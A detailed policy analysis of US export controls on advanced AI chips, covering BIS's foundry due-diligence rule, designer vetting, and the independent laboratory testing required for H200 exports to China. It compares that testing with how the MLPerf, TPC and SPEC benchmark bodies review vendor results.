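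A company that was not on the first list must apply. It must describe its ownership and any links with governments or armed forces, and list the advanced chips it expects to make, with their classifications and performance specifications. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials, which the committee can require before approving the company. Once listed, the company must report any material change, and BIS can suspend or revoke the listing. A company that is refused can apply again or seek licences for individual exports.

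Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo cannot be listed. BIS argues that they may face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries in order to get restricted chips made. Because this concern is about a company's circumstances, a clean record cannot rebut it. The ban is a reasonable precaution if the Chinese government can compel a company to lie, but it also excludes honest designers of harmless chips.

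### Authorized designers

Many designers were not on the first list, and BIS did not want to halt their production while it vetted them. So it created the temporary status of authorized designer. A company qualifies if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, neither it nor its ultimate parent is located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and it agrees to supply information to its foundry. BIS thought approved and authorized designers together would cover most designers, since customers in Taiwan and those allied countries account for the "vast majority" of foundries' revenue.

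The foundry passes the information to BIS every quarter. Its report gives the designer's name and contact details, the names and model numbers of the chips classified or presumed to be in the upper tier, and the number sold. The report has no field for TPP or transistor count, so BIS would have to ask separately for these figures, which determine whether a chip is controlled.

The foundry also completes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. They include whether it lacks a website, whether its phone number is from a different country than its address, whether it is paying more than the market price, and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges shipping. The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before it proceeds. These questions are a sensible way to catch a hastily created front company, but a better-financed front with an office,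 a website and real employees would pass many of them. None of the questions concerns the chip's design.

Authorized status was due to become harder to obtain after 13 April 2026. Six days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026. BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for official opinions, which is how companies apply, and 20 more approved designers.

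From January 2027 an unlisted designer will be authorized only if it has applied for the approved list, and only for 180 days from the date of its application. A company that applies on 31 December 2026 will keep the status until 29 June 2027. If the rule is read literally, a company that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting will lose the status on 1 January, because its 180 days will already have run out. A designer that applied promptly could be worse off than one that waited until the last day, unless BIS decides its case in time.

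### Doubts about enforcement, and the change of November 2026

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear how far the rule still applied. It had relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same week, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware reported the announcement as if it covered the foundry rule itself. In a narrower complaint, Moolenaar wrote that the announcement had left it unclear whether a foundry could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks. If it could, a Chinese company could repeat the Sophgo scheme through a front company in a third country. BIS evidently considered the foundry rule still in force, since it extended one of the rule's deadlines in April 2026.

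BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricts remote access to data centres. BIS also removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries to which advanced chips need a licence. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, attestations by foundries and packaging companies no longer help a designer overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in one of these countries. The countries are China, Russia and others in three US groups of concern, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

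In this account, the aim was to stop Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia from splitting an AI processor into pieces below the transistor limit and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan. For example, four separately packaged chips with 28 billion transistors each would all pass. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, they would have a combined TPP of about 22,000, although four small chips are usually harder to use than one large one.

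BIS now accepts these designers' word only if they are approved or authorized. A Singaporean company without a Chinese parent can apply for the approved list, but a Chinese company cannot, so its foundry needs a licence for any advanced logic chip, however small. In effect, BIS no longer accepts the transistor count as evidence where it most fears deception. The count may be no less accurate in those cases, but BIS seems to have concluded that customers could design around it, and that it would rather examine the company.

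### What vetting leaves unmeasured

A background check on a designer covers the company's past conduct and ownership, but the company still calculates the TPP on its datasheet itself. If a government-approved designer misread the rule on sparsity, or put a value in the wrong row of a table, as AMD did with its server processors, it would pass the error on to its foundry. A foundry that receives a datasheet from NVIDIA or AMD has little reason to recalculate the TPP, because the datasheet is enough to overcome the presumption.

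The figure does not have to be public either. BIS also accepts an "other attestation" in place of a datasheet, so a private letter to the foundry could be enough for a chip that Amazon or Microsoft designs for its own data centres.

BIS could reply that the rule was never meant to catch such errors. The danger it describes is an unknown customer that lies to a foundry and disappears with the chips, so the customer's identity matters more than a small error in a chip's TPP. NVIDIA has assets in the United States and would suffer badly if BIS removed it from the list, because foundries would have to presume that every advanced chip it designs is controlled. But delisting NVIDIA or Raytheon would also hurt American customers and the US armed forces, so BIS would probably do it only after a very serious offence, and a small designer has more reason to fear losing its listing.

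Foundries and packaging companies have a different conflict of interest. Their customers pay them for the chips they check, and they can lose an order if the count is above the limit. A foundry with more orders than it can fill loses little by turning one designer away, but a packaging company that depends on a few customers could lose a large part of its income. In the Sophgo case, TSMC seems to have been uninformed rather than dishonest, and it acted once TechInsights had supplied the missing fact. The prospect of a billion-dollar fine now also gives it a reason to refuse doubtful orders.

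BIS does not provide for routine checks on the attestations. It can inspect the records of listed companies, visit applicants, and investigate when something looks wrong. WilmerHale notes that the new checks supplement foundries' existing duties, so a foundry that sees signs of deception cannot ignore them just because it has a datasheet on file. But no one is required to open a sample of the exported chips and compare them with the attestations. Doing so would be fairly cheap for transistor counts, and the case that led to the rule began when a private company did this.

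### Costs for small designers, and the industry's response

Foundries had asked for something like this rule. BIS presents it as a response to public comments on the earlier controls, which commonly requested more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip is below the thresholds. A list of trusted designers and a transistor limit are much easier to apply than a general duty to be suspicious. A foundry that follows them also has a defence if a customer lied.

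The rule is less comfortable for designers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* found that it reached further than the industry had expected, because it applies to other chips as well as advanced AI ones. The 33 companies on the first list got their status without going through the application procedure that BIS set up for everyone else. BIS's estimates for the April 2026 extension imply about half an hour of paperwork per request. That seems low for a document that has to cover ownership, subsidiaries, government links, record keeping and the specifications of every planned chip, and a start-up may need to pay a lawyer to prepare it. Delay is probably a bigger problem, since a young company with one product cannot easily wait while a committee considers its application.

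Until November 2026, such companies could instead rely on attestations from foundries and packaging companies. 이 reports that mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status did so. The attestations cost the designer little and did not depend on its reputation, which made them the fairest part of the scheme for newcomers. They remain available to designers in most allied countries.

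Three days after the new rule took effect, Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, described a halt that affected processes as old as 16 and 14 nanometres and threatened supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A television chip may have far fewer than 30 billion transistors, and TSMC could confirm this in minutes from the die area, but the count no longer matters if the designer is Chinese. Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for a broad range of industries and advises companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

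## Independent laboratories: the US rule on H200 exports to China

Designers, foundries and packaging companies all earn money from the chips they vouch for. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule that opened a route for exporting NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China. To use it, an exporter must have an independent laboratory confirm the chips' performance before they leave the United States. In *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, call this requirement a relatively novel feature of US export licensing. They infer that BIS was not satisfied with exporters' and manufacturers' own certifications.

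### What the laboratory confirms

The route covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, for export from the United States to users in China or Macau. In its summary of the rule, BIS also limits the route to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out. That condition would stop a company from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, but BIS left it out of the regulation itself. The regulation does cap exports at half of what American customers have received, so a company would still have to sell a new chip in the United States first.

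The exporter declares five figures in its licence application, and BIS names four of them for the laboratory to confirm:

| Declared figure | Limit for this route | On the laboratory's list |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | Yes |
| Total memory bandwidth | Below 6,500 GB/s | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth (speed of links to other chips) | None | Yes |
| Memory capacity inside the package | None | Yes |
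| Peak power consumption at maximum TPP | None | No |

Power would have been a useful addition to BIS's list. A laboratory can measure it with ordinary equipment, and a chip that draws much more than its declared maximum is probably doing more work than its maker declared. BIS introduces the list with the word "including", so a laboratory could still measure power.

The laboratory must review every shipment, but BIS says the laboratory may choose a representative sample of chips to test. If the chips match the application, the laboratory gives the exporter a certificate, which the exporter sends to BIS before the chips leave. An exporter can apply for the licence first and promise to send the certificate later. BIS also commits to "routinely confirm" parts of what exporters certify, but sets no schedule for doing so. It can use any method it thinks appropriate, so it could test chips itself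 or ask for a laboratory's data.

BIS may never learn of a failed test, because the laboratory deals with the exporter and BIS does not require either of them to report a refusal to certify. An exporter whose chips failed could take them to a second laboratory and submit only a favorable certificate. Knowingly exporting chips under false figures would still be a crime, but BIS would have to find out about the first test some other way.

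The laboratory compares the chips with the TPP declared in the application, not with the limit of 21,000. An exporter could declare a TPP of 20,000 for the H200, which really has 15,832, and a laboratory could properly confirm that the chips perform "at or below" the declared figure. The exporter would lose little by overstating it, because the cap on exports is a share of the TPP shipped in the United States, and the exporter uses the same figure for both countries, so any error cancels out. Elsewhere, BIS asks for a certificate that the declared capabilities are "accurate", which an inflated figure is not. BIS probably cares only about chips that are faster than declared, but a laboratory has to decide which of the two statements it is signing.

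### How independent the laboratory has to be

A qualifying laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. It may not hold a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or benefit from the export beyond its testing fees. It must also have the expertise to confirm the figures.

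The exporter chooses the laboratory, pays it and gives BIS the laboratory's name and address. BIS does not approve laboratories in advance, so the exporter initially decides whether its own tester qualifies. Choosing and paying one's own tester creates the usual conflict of interest in commercial auditing, which may be more serious here because so few companies sell such chips. A laboratory that invests in equipment to test H200s could depend on NVIDIA for most of that work. BIS also does not forbid fees that depend on the result.

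However, BIS can revoke a laboratory's status at any time and for any reason. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it names another. A revocation could hold up billions of dollars of sales, so a large exporter has good reason to pick a laboratory that BIS is likely to trust. This safeguard works only if BIS can detect bad work.

BIS prohibited the laboratory from owning part of the exporter but did not prohibit the exporter from owning the laboratory. An exporter's subsidiary might therefore meet the wording of the rule if it earned only testing fees. Similarly, a laboratory that owns shares in NVIDIA, the manufacturer, could qualify if a server company exports the chips and NVIDIA is not a party to the sale.

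BIS plainly did not intend this, since the preamble, which explains the rule, excludes laboratories with any ties to manufacturers or suppliers. Law firms have summarised the rule similarly. Mortlock and colleagues write that the laboratory must have no financial ties to any party, and Covington (2026) that it must be independent of any party. Both descriptions require more independence than the text of the regulation does. A court would probably read "third-party" in light of the preamble, and BIS could revoke the status of an exporter's subsidiary without giving a reason, so NVIDIA would be unwise to use one of its own. But a less visible link, such as a shared investor or a large consulting contract, might go unnoticed.

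BIS does not require accreditation or prescribe a test method. Two competent laboratories could therefore test the same H200 with different software, cooling and firmware and get different figures, and BIS would have no standard for judging either one wrong. An accreditation body applying ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, would normally examine such choices and the laboratory's record keeping. Without accreditation, BIS would have to examine them itself.

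BIS's press release announcing the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the regulation contains no security test for the chips. The exporter must describe how the buyer will physically protect them, but a laboratory in the United States could not examine those protections because they are at the buyer's premises.

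### Why a speed test cannot set an upper limit

The laboratory has to confirm that the chip's figures are "at or below" those in the application, but a speed test can only disprove a declared maximum, if the chip exceeds it. An H200 that performs 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second in a test might do more with better software, colder cooling water or a different power setting.

Tests of memory bandwidth and link speed have the same weakness. Memory capacity is easier to verify, because the laboratory can count the memory stacks in an X-ray image of the package and find out how much each one holds. The X-ray shows every stack even if firmware makes part of the memory unavailable.

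A speed test can still help detect substituted chips. The United States does not allow China to buy NVIDIA's most advanced chips, and someone might try to ship them in boxes marked H200. Their TPP is far above 21,000, so a well-run test would expose them unless the sender had first slowed them down in firmware. The laboratory could also look at the dies, which are a different size in a different model.

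To support an upper limit, the laboratory has to reconstruct the calculation behind the peak and show that none of its factors can be larger than the maker says. The evidence for these factors is in several places, and the laboratory needs the designer's help to reach most of it:

| What the laboratory has to establish | Evidence | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of compute units on the silicon | Layout file, or photographs of an opened chip | Designer or foundry; anyone willing to destroy a chip |
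| Operations per unit in each cycle | Design documents, or a test at a fixed low clock speed | Designer; anyone with a working chip |
| Which units are off, and whether permanently | Record of the fuses burned at the factory, with tools to read them | Designer |
| Highest possible clock speed | Firmware settings and the design of the clock circuits | Designer |
| Whether an update could change any of this | Firmware code, and control of the keys that authorise updates | Designer |

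The test at a low clock speed is a way around the problem of heat. Makers' own management software usually lets a user fix the clock. At 1,000 MHz an MI325X should stay cool enough to keep all its units busy, and its theoretical rate is:

304 units × 2,048 operations × 1,000 million cycles ≈ 623 trillion operations per second

If the chip comes very close to that figure, the laboratory has good evidence of how many operations it performs per clock cycle, and can multiply that number by the top clock speed to calculate peak performance. The laboratory must still establish the top clock speed and confirm that the chip has no disabled units that could be switched on later.

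### The MI325X and its disabled units

For the MI325X, those further units matter a great deal. The chip has eight processor dies with 40 compute units each, or 320 in all. AMD disables two on every die, presumably so that it can still use dies with small defects. If all 320 ran at the top clock speed, the TPP would be:

320 × 2,048 × 2,100 million ≈ 1,376 trillion operations per second

1,376 × 16 ≈ 22,020

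The chip's TPP of 20,918 is within 0.4 percent of the limit, and switching on two of its 16 disabled units would raise it to about 21,057, which is over the limit. To rule this out with a speed test alone, the laboratory would need a result accurate to better than 0.7 percent, which is hard to get when software overhead takes up some of the chip's time.

BIS names the MI325X as an example of a chip that qualifies, so it evidently does not count the disabled units. That is reasonable if the disabling is permanent. To confirm this, a laboratory would need the fuse record or other proof that no firmware can re-enable the units, which only AMD could supply.

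The H200 is a simpler case to judge against the legal limit, because its clock would have to run about a third faster before the chip reached 21,000. A laboratory could be quite uncertain about the details and still be confident that the chip qualifies. But the certificate refers to the declared figure. If NVIDIA declares exactly 15,832, the laboratory has no margin, and a chip whose clock can run even slightly faster than the speed assumed in the datasheet would not be "at or below" the declaration.

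BIS gives the laboratory no right to see layout files, fuse records or firmware. A laboratory could refuse to certify without them, and NVIDIA or AMD could then provide them under a confidentiality agreement. A server company that exports chips it bought from NVIDIA probably does not have these documents. Some certificates will probably be based on the datasheet and a speed test result below the datasheet figure. In that case the laboratory has confirmed that the chips are the right model and work as expected, but it is relying on the manufacturer for the upper limit on their performance.

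BIS also does not ask the laboratory to record which firmware the chips were running, so an inspector could not tell from the certificate whether a later update had lifted a limit.

### How many chips to test

BIS did not set a sample size. The arithmetic is simple if the laboratory picks chips at random from a large shipment. Suppose that 5 percent of the chips do not match the application. Each chip the laboratory picks then has a 95 percent chance of being good, and the chance that 59 in a row are all good is:

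0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If 5 percent or more of the shipment were nonconforming, the laboratory would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing all 59 chips pass. If they do all pass, it can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the chips in the shipment are nonconforming. To lower that limit to 1 percent, it needs 299 passes, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

The two Chinese companies that first received H200s in quantity got about 10,000 each. For a shipment of that size:

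| Chips tested, with no failures | Share of bad chips ruled out with 95% confidence | Number of chips in a shipment of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% or more | 4,500 |
| 59 | 5% or more | 500 |
| 299 | 1% or more | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more | 10 |

(Slightly smaller samples would do for a shipment of exactly 10,000, since the laboratory does not test the same chip twice.)

Testing a sample of 299 chips would be a good way to catch an exporter who replaced a tenth of a shipment with better chips, but not one who hid a single server's worth. If eight of the 10,000 chips were forbidden models, the laboratory would have only about a 22 percent chance of picking at least one. Whether that is acceptable depends on BIS's concerns. Eight chips make little difference to China's computing power, and a smuggler has easier ways to move them than in a licensed shipment that goes through a laboratory.

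These numbers hold only if the laboratory can choose from the whole shipment. If the exporter brings a tray of chips to the laboratory, 59 passes support a conclusion about that tray only. NVIDIA also commonly sells H200s on boards of eight. A laboratory that tests eight boards has tested 64 chips, but if someone swapped chips a whole board at a time, it has made only eight independent picks. Even if all eight boards pass, up to 31 percent of the boards in the shipment could still be bad.

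These figures also hold only if every bad chip fails the test. If the test catches only half of the bad chips, 59 passes rule out a bad share of 10 percent instead of 5. And if every chip in the shipment has the same hidden capability, such as extra speed held back by a firmware limit that the buyer can remove, a laboratory that relies on a speed test will pass all 10,000 of them. To find such a capability, examining one chip thoroughly with the design files is more useful than running 299 speed tests.

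The cost of sampling is modest compared with the value of the goods. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that the cap would allow exports equivalent to almost 900,000 H200s. If these went out in shipments of 10,000, a laboratory that took 299 chips from each would test about 27,000. Most of the expense would probably come from unpacking and repacking the boards and delaying the shipments.

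### Testing in the United States and the 25 percent tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, close to the Chinese customers. Under the new policy, the chips go to a laboratory in the United States and then back to Asia. When they enter the United States, they incur a 25 percent tariff, which President Trump imposed on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released its rule.

Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would receive a 25 percent payment on these sales. The Constitution does not let the government tax exports, so it could not collect the money as the chips left the country. CNAS sees a "dual purpose" in the testing requirement. The laboratory verifies the chips, and sending them there lets the government charge an import tariff instead of an export fee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the arrangement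 in similar terms. Covington is more cautious about the law, writing that foreign-made chips would "presumably" incur the tariff when they enter for testing.

The details of the tariff support this reading. It applies to chips in two narrow bands, which Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
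|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X (20,918 and about 6,000) |

According to CNAS, these are the only two chips that fall under both the tariff and the licensing rule. The older H100's slower memory puts it outside the first band, so an exporter could send it by the same route without paying the tariff. The exemptions support the same conclusion. Mayer Brown lists them for American data centres, repairs, research and development, start-ups and several other domestic uses, but there is none for chips that enter the country only for laboratory testing.

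The tariff could have worked without the testing clause, however. BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and still presumes it will deny applications to ship directly from Taiwan, so that condition alone would have brought the chips into the country. BIS also has other reasons to want the tests done in the United States, where it can visit the laboratory, demand its records and keep the chips under US jurisdiction between testing and export. And it would have had little reason to list four figures for confirmation if it only wanted to bring the chips into the country. Most likely, officials planned the rule and the tariff together, and the tariff helped determine where the testing would happen. It's less clear whether BIS would have required any testing without the tariff.

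Whatever the motive, the tariff gives the government a financial interest in these exports. If customs officers value the chips at their sale price, $2.4 billion of sales brings in about $600 million. The tariff is due when the chips arrive, before the laboratory tests them, so a single failed batch might not cost the Treasury much, but a halt to the trade would. Mortlock and colleagues note that BIS also manages the tariff programme, so the agency that can disqualify a laboratory also has a stake in sales continuing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, pressed its staff to approve H200 sales faster. That pressure concerned licences, not laboratory certificates, but an agency is less likely to check either closely when it is rushing.

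### Shipments in 2026

The trade started slowly. In late February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that NVIDIA had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported from the same hearing that these exports included chips sent to Hong Kong.

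By 19 August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By then the main obstacle seems to have been the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology and issued import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US had licensed up to 100,000 chips per company but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

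NVIDIA stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China in the autumn. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors in November that there were no current plans for more shipments and did not explain why. The US had approved ten Chinese buyers. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to import them.

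These figures are hard to reconcile. If NVIDIA had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, the average price would have been $4,000, which is far too low for an H200. NVIDIA may not yet have booked most of them as sales, or the estimate may be wrong.

Reporters have named several of the buyers but not the laboratories, and neither BIS nor NVIDIA seems to have published a certificate. An exporter must tell BIS which laboratory it used, but BIS has no duty to tell anyone else. If the 600,000 chips came through the United States under this rule, a laboratory should have certified every shipment. Outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratory tested five chips from each shipment or 299, whether it saw any design files, or who owns it. Publishing the laboratory's name would be an easy improvement, because the rule depends on the laboratory's independence.

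### Disputes over the buyers

Most critics of the rule doubt that anyone can control who uses the chips after they arrive, and they say little about the chips' specifications. The exporter must certify that no military user will have the chips or remote access to them, and must collect a description of how the buyer screens its own customers. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, argues that such certifications are hard to make credibly and that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that one was knowingly false. He points out that the US Defense Department lists Tencent, a likely buyer, as a Chinese military company.

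CNAS makes a similar argument about cloud computing. A Chinese company can let the armed forces use its H200s over a network without moving the chips, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the military and the security services. Asking Alibaba to report such a customer to the US government is therefore unrealistic. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, likewise concludes in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that controlling end users and end uses isn't feasible, and it expects the sales to help prohibited military users.

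The New York Times found more basic problems in November 2026, when its reporters visited the addresses of two approved buyers. They found empty offices, in buildings whose receptionists did not know the companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, which summarised the investigation, the companies' executives often had links to firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. One of the companies, New Matrix, had permission to assemble H200 servers and had ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted firm, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted that either the Commerce Department or NVIDIA was doing the necessary checks.

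NVIDIA has defended the sales by saying that the Commerce Department has vetted the customers. In a January statement to Axios, reported in *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips*, it accused critics of unintentionally helping foreign competitors that are on US blacklists. The reports of empty offices weaken the claim about vetting, although an empty office does not prove that chips went to the military.

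Even a perfect laboratory certificate would not have prevented any of this. When BIS wrote the rule, the H200 was already one of the best-known chips in the world. NVIDIA had sold an estimated two million of them, and customers had been running them for well over a year. BIS required independent confirmation of the chip's specifications, which were the easiest facts to look up, but relied largely on exporters and buyers to report who the buyers were and what they did. Testing would be more useful for an unfamiliar chip from a company that publishes no datasheet, or for one as close to the limit as the MI325X.

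CNAS suggests requiring location verification, in which a chip helps to show where it is, and notes that NVIDIA has reportedly developed technology for this. Location verification could reveal that a buyer had moved its chips to a forbidden site, but not that a forbidden user was renting them remotely. BIS addressed remote use in its November rule, which requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

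## Industry benchmark bodies: MLPerf, SPEC and the TPC

BIS let the H200 laboratories choose their own test. The computer industry already has a public set of speed tests for AI hardware, called MLPerf. The consortium that runs it, MLCommons, has more than 125 members and affiliates (MLCommons, 2026). Chipmakers and server companies run the tests on their own machines, and their competitors check the results before publication.

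### How MLPerf produces a result

MLPerf has separate suites for training and for inference, which means running a model that is already trained. Each training test specifies a dataset and a quality target, and the score is the time a system takes to reach the target. In one test, described in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, a system fine-tunes Llama 2 70B on government reports until the model's prediction error falls to 0.925. Without a target, a vendor could gain speed by using arithmetic too imprecise for the model to learn well.

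Training times vary from run to run, so submitters repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. The averages are still uncertain by about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent for image tests.

Inference tests mostly measure throughput, for example in tokens per second. In the "offline" scenario, all the requests are available from the start. In the "server" scenario, they arrive at random times and the system must answer within a time limit, which usually lowers the score.

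Vendors can enter MLPerf's closed division, where everyone runs the same model, or its open division, where they may change the model. Only the closed division is meant for comparing hardware.

The vendor uploads its code, its logs and a description of the system. A 2024 version of MLCommons' submission rules requires the description to give the accelerator's name, memory and cooling. The clock speed is optional, although a regulator would need it to calculate the chip's peak performance.

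### Review by competitors

During the review, submitters can inspect all of each other's code and results, but the public can't see any of it. Every submitter has to review at least one other submission. A submitter that objects must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. In the sample schedule, submitters have a week to file objections, a week to settle them and a week to fix their code, and MLCommons publishes the results the week after.

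A review committee tries to settle objections by consensus. If it cannot, the submitting organisations vote, with one vote each. They may vote on their own submissions, because MLCommons relies on a "balance of interests" instead of excluding people with a conflict of interest. Chairs from organisations that did not submit can break a tie, and if none is willing, a random number generator does.

A submitter that loses in review can correct its code, move to the open division or withdraw. The committee may waive an error that changes performance by less than 2 percent, and it can exclude a deceptive submission by a two-thirds vote. Deliberations are confidential and a submitter can withdraw any result shortly before publication, so outsiders may never hear of a result that failed review. Failed laboratory tests under BIS's H200 rule can go unreported in the same way.

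MLCommons also has auditors check some submissions. According to its *MLPerf Audit Guidelines*, the auditor compares the hardware with the submitted description, including the accelerator model and its memory. The vendor must use the code it submitted and explain any discrepancy in writing. Such an audit would expose a vendor that had tested a different chip from the one it named.

After publication, any MLCommons member can challenge a result. A panel of at least four MLPerf chairs screens the challenge and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest. The rules for this stage cover errors that inflated performance by more than about 5 percent. MLCommons records modified and invalidated results in a public change log.

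Some published MLPerf figures have not been reviewed. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that runs a test without submitting the result to call it unverified. NVIDIA (2026) reported unverified reruns in November for Vera Rubin, its newest accelerator platform, alongside its reviewed results. In MLPerf Endpoints, a new suite that tests AI agents, vendors can publish provisional results before peer review. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, used a provisional result to advertise a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt, and noted in the small print that the result could still change.

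### Who takes part, and which chips are missing

MLCommons named 24 submitters in its June 2026 training round. They included AMD, Google and NVIDIA, but most were companies that build servers or rent out computing power, such as Dell, Supermicro and CoreWeave. Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, and Amazon, which designs Trainium, were not among the submitters, nor were Meta and Intel.

The latest MLPerf training round, version 6.1, came out on 16 November. NVIDIA's platforms were the only ones with results on all seven tests, and they had the fastest time on each. They accounted for 80 percent of the closed-division submissions. Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own Ironwood chip and some on NVIDIA's.

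Companies can also skip individual rounds and tests. Google did not enter Ironwood in the April 2026 inference round, according to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. AMD took part but left out the test based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and said it meant to submit later. By September, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X accelerators had come first on that test, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). NVIDIA's largest entry had 288 accelerators, so AMD's lead does not show that its chip is faster.

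The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* described the April MLPerf results as only partly comparable, because each company chose the models, scenarios and system sizes that suited it.

### The TPC's auditors

Since 1988, two older bodies have also had to deal with vendors testing their own products. One of them, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), publishes benchmarks for database systems. For its main tests, such as TPC-C and TPC-H, an auditor certified by the TPC must verify a result before the vendor can publish it. For simpler tests that come as ready-made kits, the vendor may choose a review by a panel of TPC members instead. After publication, other members have 60 days to challenge the result.

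The vendor pays the TPC auditor, just as an exporter pays its laboratory under the H200 rule. But the TPC certifies auditors in advance, which BIS does not do for laboratories. The TPC also bars auditors who have financial ties to the vendor or to any supplier of a component in the tested system, or who have advised on performance for the benchmark under audit. A similar clause in BIS's rule would have barred any laboratory that owns shares in NVIDIA.

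An auditor can only apply the existing rules. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database solely to raise its scores on an early TPC test. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification. The TPC then banned "benchmark specials", meaning features that exist mainly to improve a test result.

### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes the best-known tests of general-purpose processors. Its members, many of them hardware companies, review results before SPEC posts them. In early 2024 SPEC nevertheless marked more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors as non-compliant.

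The fault was in Intel's compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC ruled that one of the compiler's optimisations relied on advance knowledge of the code and data in a SPEC CPU 2017 test, which converts XML documents into web pages, and would help few other programs. SPEC's rules allow only optimisations that are useful more widely. SPEC left the affected results in its database with a warning and stopped accepting new ones that used the optimisation.

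A trick on one test has a limited effect on the total. The main integer score is the geometric mean of ten tests, so if one test ran 50 percent faster (an invented figure), the score would rise by about 4 percent:

1.5^(1/10) ≈ 1.041

That is enough to affect a close comparison between two processors, and it is more than ten times the margin by which the MI325X falls under BIS's limit.

The reviewers could see which compiler a vendor had used and its settings, but they could not read the source code of Intel's compiler. MLPerf has the same weakness. Vendors must show their benchmark code, but commercially available systems may use software libraries released only as binaries, which reviewers cannot easily read. A vendor could hide an optimisation aimed at one MLPerf test in such a library.

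| | Who runs the test | Who checks it before publication | What can happen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf | Vendor | Rival submitters, with some audits | Members object; MLCommons logs changes |
| TPC | Vendor | Certified auditor, or a members' panel for some tests | Members challenge within 60 days |
| SPEC CPU 2017 | Vendor | Committee of members | SPEC marks the result non-compliant |

### What competitors will and will not catch

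Competitors are good at reviewing inflated claims. An AMD engineer who has spent months tuning the same test knows which shortcuts are tempting and roughly how fast NVIDIA's system should be. AMD also loses sales if NVIDIA's claim is too high, so it has a reason to pay the engineer to check it. A government would struggle to hire people with the same experience, and an independent laboratory might have to get that expertise from the chipmakers.

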